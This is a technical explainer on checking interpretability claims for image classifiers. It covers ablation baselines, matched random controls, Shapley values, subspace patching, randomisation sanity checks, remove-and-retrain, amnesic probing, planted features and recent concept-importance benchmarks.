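1. State the claim, including the layer, the direction, the two classes and the scope. For one photograph, the evidence is the change in its margin. For a class, it is the average change over images of that class and the share of decisions that reverse. For the whole model, it is the change in accuracy across all classes.
2. Choose the direction, its sign and any threshold on one set of images, and keep other images for the test. If two singular values are nearly tied, test the subspace they span, because the individual vectors are unstable.
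3. Ablate the direction in the held-out images and record the changes in margin and accuracy.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, removing the same amount of activation, and with directions that have low scores.
5. Accept the claim only if the chosen direction changes the output clearly more than these controls do.

Ablation can affect margin and accuracy differently. If it lowers every margin from 5 to 1, accuracy stays the same even though most of the evidence is gone. If many margins are close to zero, a slight change in them can alter accuracy considerably.

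### What replaces the direction

Let a be the activation and v a direction of length one. The simplest ablation subtracts the component along v:

a′ = a − (v · a) v

More generally, we can set the projection to any value c:

a′ = a + (c − v · a) v

Zero ablation sets c to 0. Mean ablation sets c to the average projection over a reference set of images. Resampling takes c from another randomly chosen image and averages the result over many draws.

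When the singular vector is a right singular vector of a layer's weights, the activation a is the layer's input. Zero ablation then changes that layer's output exactly as setting the singular value s_i to zero would. In a network with skip connections, however, editing the activation may also change the values that bypass the layer.

Zero can be a poor replacement for a projection. Suppose one direction has a projection of 10 in every image, and a second has a projection of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The margin of cat over dog is the sum of the two projections minus 10, so it is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The first direction carries no information about the class, but zeroing its projection changes the margins to −9 and −11, so the classifier classifies every cat as a dog. Mean ablation and resampling both replace the projection with 10, which leaves the margins unchanged.

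Replacing a projection with its mean can also mislead. Suppose a projection p is 1 in half the images and −1 in the other half, and the margin is |p| − 0.5. The margin is 0.5 for every image, so it doesn't matter which of the two values an image has. Mean ablation sets p to 0, a value no image has, which changes every margin to −0.5 and reverses every decision. Resampling p leaves every margin at 0.5.

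Resampling also requires choosing which images to take c from. Replacing a cat photograph's c with a value from a dog picture tests whether the difference between the classes along v matters, while using a value from another cat picture tests only the variation among cats. Each value of c is realistic by itself, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be.

*Why Fake?* (2026) applies replacement to deepfake detectors. It splits an internal representation into a base part and a set of concept coefficients, then replaces one example's coefficients with those of a second example. After the replacement, the detector gave the same answer as it had for the second example 87.34% of the time. This supports the coefficients only as a group, because the test replaces them all together.

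Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that setting a concept to a baseline such as zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any the network normally produces. These are good reasons to use several baselines and matched controls, since a claim that holds only under zero ablation is weak.

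### Matched controls

Ablating a random direction usually removes much less of the activation than ablating a top singular vector v. Suppose the activation has 512 entries and a length of 10, and its projection onto v is 6. Its projection onto a random direction would typically have a size of about 10/√512, or 0.44. Comparing the two ablations would then mean comparing changes of very different sizes.

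We can match the amount in two ways. The first is to subtract a vector of length 6 along a random direction, but this usually adds something new to the activation, whose length grows to about 11.7 instead of shrinking to 8. The second is to remove a random subspace of about 184 dimensions, which removes a length of about 6 but affects many directions at once. Neither control is perfect, so it is worth running both. If v is no different from the 99 random directions we compare it with, it has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest change.

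Comparing high-scoring directions with low-scoring ones tests whether the score ranks directions correctly. A comparison with random directions can miss a ranking error, because a high-scoring direction might matter more than a random one but less than the lowest-scoring one. The low-scoring control would reveal the error in the earlier example, where removing a signal of 10 left the decision unchanged but removing a signal of 1 reversed it.

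*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing the top concepts with an equal number of random concepts that also contribute positively to the prediction. It makes this comparison both by removing the chosen concepts, to test whether they are necessary for the prediction, and by keeping only those concepts, to test whether they are sufficient.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure changes in the margin between two classes. They tested a ResNet-50 on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, with ten concept directions for each target class. The sign of each score predicts which way the margin will move when that direction is removed. For example, removing a direction should lower the margin of "beagle" over "English foxhound" if the direction supports "beagle", and raise it if the direction supports "English foxhound". When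 they removed two directions at a time, choosing them by this ranking moved the margin the predicted way more than choosing them by a random ranking did. Their ranking also did better than one based on importance for the target class alone, especially for directions that supported the rival class.

Visser and colleagues get their directions from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which writes each activation as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative entries or weights. These directions may not be perpendicular, so removing one can bring back part of another that was already removed. In the earlier example, stripes lay along (1, 0) and fur along (0.6, 0.8). Removing stripes from the activation (1.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), and then removing fur gives (−0.38, 0.29), which has a component along the stripes direction again. To avoid this, they remove the whole subspace that the selected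 directions span. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they can be removed one at a time.

### Removing one direction at a time

Networks often have more than one source of evidence for the same answer. Suppose the projections onto two directions are a and b, and

margin = max(a, b) − 0.5

When the projections a and b both equal 1, the margin is 0.5. Zeroing either one alone leaves the margin at 0.5, so each direction appears irrelevant when tested separately. Zeroing both lowers the margin to −0.5 and reverses the decision.

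The opposite error occurs if the margin is min(a, b) − 0.5. Removing either direction lowers the margin by 1, and so does removing both, but adding the separate effects would give 2.

Joint ablation reveals both patterns, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten directions already have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, summarise the combinations in one number per direction. To compute them, we remove the directions one after another in every possible order, record how much each removal lowers the margin, and average each direction's results over the orders. In the first example, removing direction a lowers the margin by 0 if a is removed first and by 1 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

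| Drop in the margin | max(a, b) − 0.5 | min(a, b) − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove b only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the drop from removing both directions, but they are the same in the two columns. They don't show whether either direction alone would have been enough or whether the decision needed both, so we should report the joint ablations alongside them. The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows exponentially with the number of directions, and Kumar and Ahuja had to use an approximation for a method that starts from 100.

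### The dispute over subspace patching

Activation patching copies part of the activation from one input into the network's calculation for another. Subspace patching copies only the component along chosen directions, so it is replacement with c taken from a specific input. Even if the output changes to match the input that the component came from, the network may not normally use those directions.

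Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong, because the intervention may activate a dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two entries, (p, q). The entry p is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, but later layers ignore it. The entry q affects the output but is 0 for every animal. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from a striped animal into a plain one changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because q is now 1, a value that no real animal produces.

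Zero ablation along the diagonal also changes q, because it turns the striped animal's (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Singular vectors of weights can mix entries in this way because the SVD doesn't depend on the activations that occur in practice or on the later layers.

One check is to split the direction into a part that the next matrix maps to zero and a remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. In the example, the remainder is the q axis. Both animals have q = 0, so patching along that axis changes nothing. Patching along the diagonal had an effect only because the diagonal combines the two parts.

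Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitively correct explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

A pathway can look dormant because two effects cancel. Suppose stripes add (1, 1) to the activation and fur adds (0, −1). If stripes and fur always occur together, q is always 0, even though stripes without fur would raise it by 1. A failed split test is therefore a reason to try more varied inputs before rejecting the direction.

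### Randomising the weights or the labels

The tests so far show whether a direction affects the output. A score can also be checked with randomisation tests, which show whether it depends on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for heat maps.

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version randomises successive layers from the output down to the input, and another randomises a single layer at a time. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training data but accuracy no better than chance on new images. If the new network's maps still resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain the relationship between images and labels.

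Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. Their signs changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several more stages because it came from the input. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

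Eigen-CAM fails the first step of the weight test because its map doesn't depend on the classifier's final layer. Scores based on a layer's own weights change when we randomise that layer, but passing the test this way means little, because a map of random noise would also change between networks.

The outcome can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. These results gave no reason to prefer either method, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test.

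### Deleting and retraining

When accuracy falls after we delete part of an input, the part may have been informative, or the network may not be used to damaged inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these two explanations with ROAR (remove and retrain). They replace the pixels ranked highest by the method being tested with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and train new networks from scratch. If accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels probably held information that the remaining ones don't.

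Retraining can make a large difference. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but newly trained networks reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images. The basic heat-map methods in the study did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only two techniques, both of which combine many noisy estimates, did clearly better.

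Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use evidence that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data can illustrate this. Each example has 16 numbers, four of which are weakly related to the label. A much stronger disturbance, unrelated to the label, affects all 16. Deleting the other 12 numbers quickly makes a fitted linear model perform worse, but a refitted model performs just as well until some of the four informative numbers are also deleted. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes the 12 numbers look important.

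Yet the original model can use those numbers to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Retraining shows that a model can learn to work without them. Deleting them without retraining shows that the original model relied on them, which is closer to what we want when explaining how an existing classifier reached a decision, provided the replacement is realistic. The same applies to singular directions, because fine-tuning can compensate for small singular values that are missing from the start.

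Such data are also a useful test for projection scores because the disturbance, like the lighting in the earlier example, accounts for most of the variance but does not affect the label.

A heat map's ROAR result can also improve when the map has become no more informative about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this by blurring heat maps with a standard filter that uses no information about the network. In the 2026 version of the paper, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second filter, which spreads out the largest values, improved it in 74.

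The shape of the deleted area appears to be the reason. A model retrained on photographs of birds with half the pixels deleted at random reached 71.0% accuracy. When the deleted pixels instead formed one randomly placed rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28.2%, because neighbouring pixels could no longer make up for the missing ones. Neither pattern depends on the model. Eigen-CAM's coarse maps may benefit from the same bias.

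*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits ROAD, a successor to ROAR, with showing a related problem called leakage, in which the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model, but Song and colleagues found that it has the same bias towards blurred maps, in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

Deleting singular directions can leak the class label in a similar way. If we always delete direction 1 for cats and direction 2 for dogs, a retrained network can identify the class by checking which projection is zero. Deleting the same directions from every image prevents this.

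### Removing a known property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) start with a property, such as a word's part of speech, and ask whether BERT uses it to predict words. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the activations, remove the directions the probe uses, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until linear probes can no longer recover the property, then measure how well BERT predicts words.

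One control removes random directions, as many as were removed for the property, and compares the damage. Another gives the model back the correct value of the property and lets it adapt, to test whether the missing property explains the damage. Removing part of speech hurt word prediction much more than removing random directions did, while removing the markers of where phrases begin and end made little difference. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property affected word prediction.

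We can use this method to check what a singular vector represents. If a direction supposedly represents stripes, removing all linear information about stripes should eliminate most of the direction's effect on the margin. The random control removes the same number of directions but not the same amount of activation, so it needs the correction described above. Later layers can also recover a property nonlinearly after its linear information is removed.

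### Planting a feature

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the correct importance scores. We can create a case where we know part of the answer by adding a feature to the training images, such as a small mark on every picture of a cat. We first have to confirm that the network relies on the mark, because it may not use it if the original images already provide enough evidence. One way is to add the mark to pictures of dogs and count how many the network then classifies as cats.

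A useful score should then rank a direction that responds to the mark near the top for marked cats. We can also train a second network on images where the mark appears equally often in both classes. The mark may still produce a large projection there, but it no longer helps predict the label. If the score stays just as high, it measures the mark's presence rather than its effect on the decision.

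*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with pictures of digits and shapes, where the same picture has a different correct explanation in each network. However, planted features tend to be simple and easy to locate, so a method that finds a mark in the corner may still miss a subtle combination of texture and shape.

### Evaluations of concept importance in 2025 and 2026

Recent work evaluates whole sets of directions, usually called concepts. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) point out that methods such as NMF favour high-variance directions, and that a close reconstruction of the activations can still change the predictions. For example, they took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and rebuilt their activations from the concepts found by CRAFT, an earlier NMF method. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

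FACE therefore adds the predictions to the objective. If A is the matrix of activations, A′ its reconstruction and h the classifier's final layer, it minimises

½ |A − A′|² + λ KL(h(A), h(A′))

where KL measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities and λ sets its weight. Bhusal and colleagues then removed concepts from most to least important and measured the loss of accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-34, where a higher score means a faster loss:

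| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

ICE is another NMF method. FACE led on all three datasets, but its advantage over CRAFT on CelebA was about as large as the variation between CRAFT's runs. The results support using the classifier's output when choosing directions. Bhusal and colleagues ran no user study, so the results don't show that people understand the resulting concepts better. The deletion test is also open to Kumar and Ahuja's objections.

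Kumar and Ahuja propose a test without deletion, called SURF. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance score and adds up the results:

predicted logit = α_1 p_1 + α_2 p_2 + …

where p_k is the strength of concept k and α_k its importance. SURF then compares these predictions with the real outputs for all classes. Its probability error runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

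To check the test itself, they first scored an explanation built from the final layer's own weights, which got a perfect score, as it should. With random importance scores, the error rose to 0.862. An older measure, which rebuilds the activation and ignores the importance scores, still gave a perfect result. Even in SURF, random importance scores left the top class correct for 97.5% of the images, so agreement on the top class is a weak check.

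The benchmark includes CDISCO, the SVD method from Graziani and colleagues. With five directions per class on a 101-class task, its scores reproduced the network's top class for 0.2% of the images and had a probability error of 0.932, compared with 0.195 for the best method, a sparse autoencoder. This is strong evidence against reading CDISCO's scores as amounts that add up to a logit. It is weaker evidence against using them for their intended purpose, ranking directions within a class, because differences in scale between classes could make the sums wrong without changing those rankings. Kumar and Ahuja also had to rewrite the gradient calculation because it was missing from the published code.

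Graziani and colleagues' own tests were more favourable. When they covered the image regions that responded most to a class's top five directions, accuracy dropped by at least 80% for 962 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They acknowledge that covering pixels makes the images unlike the training images. Covering random regions of equal size and shape would show how much of the drop comes from covering pixels alone.

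Some tests of a score can't fail. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reconstructs a class score as a sum of concept contributions, then subtracts the largest contributions and measures how far the score drops. The drop must equal the sum of the subtracted contributions, whatever the original CLIP model does. To test the model, we have to change its activations or its input and run it again.

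The ranking can fail even if the directions are good. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) ranked the same concepts by TCAV, which uses derivatives, and by Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when the concepts vary. Sobol indices gave the better order in deletion and insertion tests, both for NMF concepts and for directions from PCA.

The names given to directions need a separate check. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether the concepts that a model reports as most important are present in the image. The score on this test was only 39.2% for the single most important concept. One explanation cited a "white throat" for an American redstart with a black throat. Even if the direction with that name affects the decision, this doesn't show that a white throat did.

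### What each check can refute

| Check | A bad result refutes | A good result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation with matched random directions | That this direction, on its own, has an unusual effect | What the direction represents |
| Comparison with low-scoring directions | That the score ranks directions by their effect | That the size of each score is accurate |
| Joint ablation | That directions with no separate effect are irrelevant | How to divide the joint effect among them |
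| Splitting a patched direction | That the useful part of the direction has the effect by itself | That the network uses the direction on other inputs |
| Randomising weights or labels | That the score depends on what the network learned | That the score is more than noise |
| Deletion and retraining | That the deleted part held information found nowhere else | That the original network used that information |
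| Amnesic probing | That the task needs the linear information removed | That one particular direction carried the property |
| Planted feature | That the method reliably finds a cue the network uses | That it finds subtler cues in ordinary images |
| Rebuilding the logits (SURF) | That the scores add up to the network's outputs | That people can understand the concepts |
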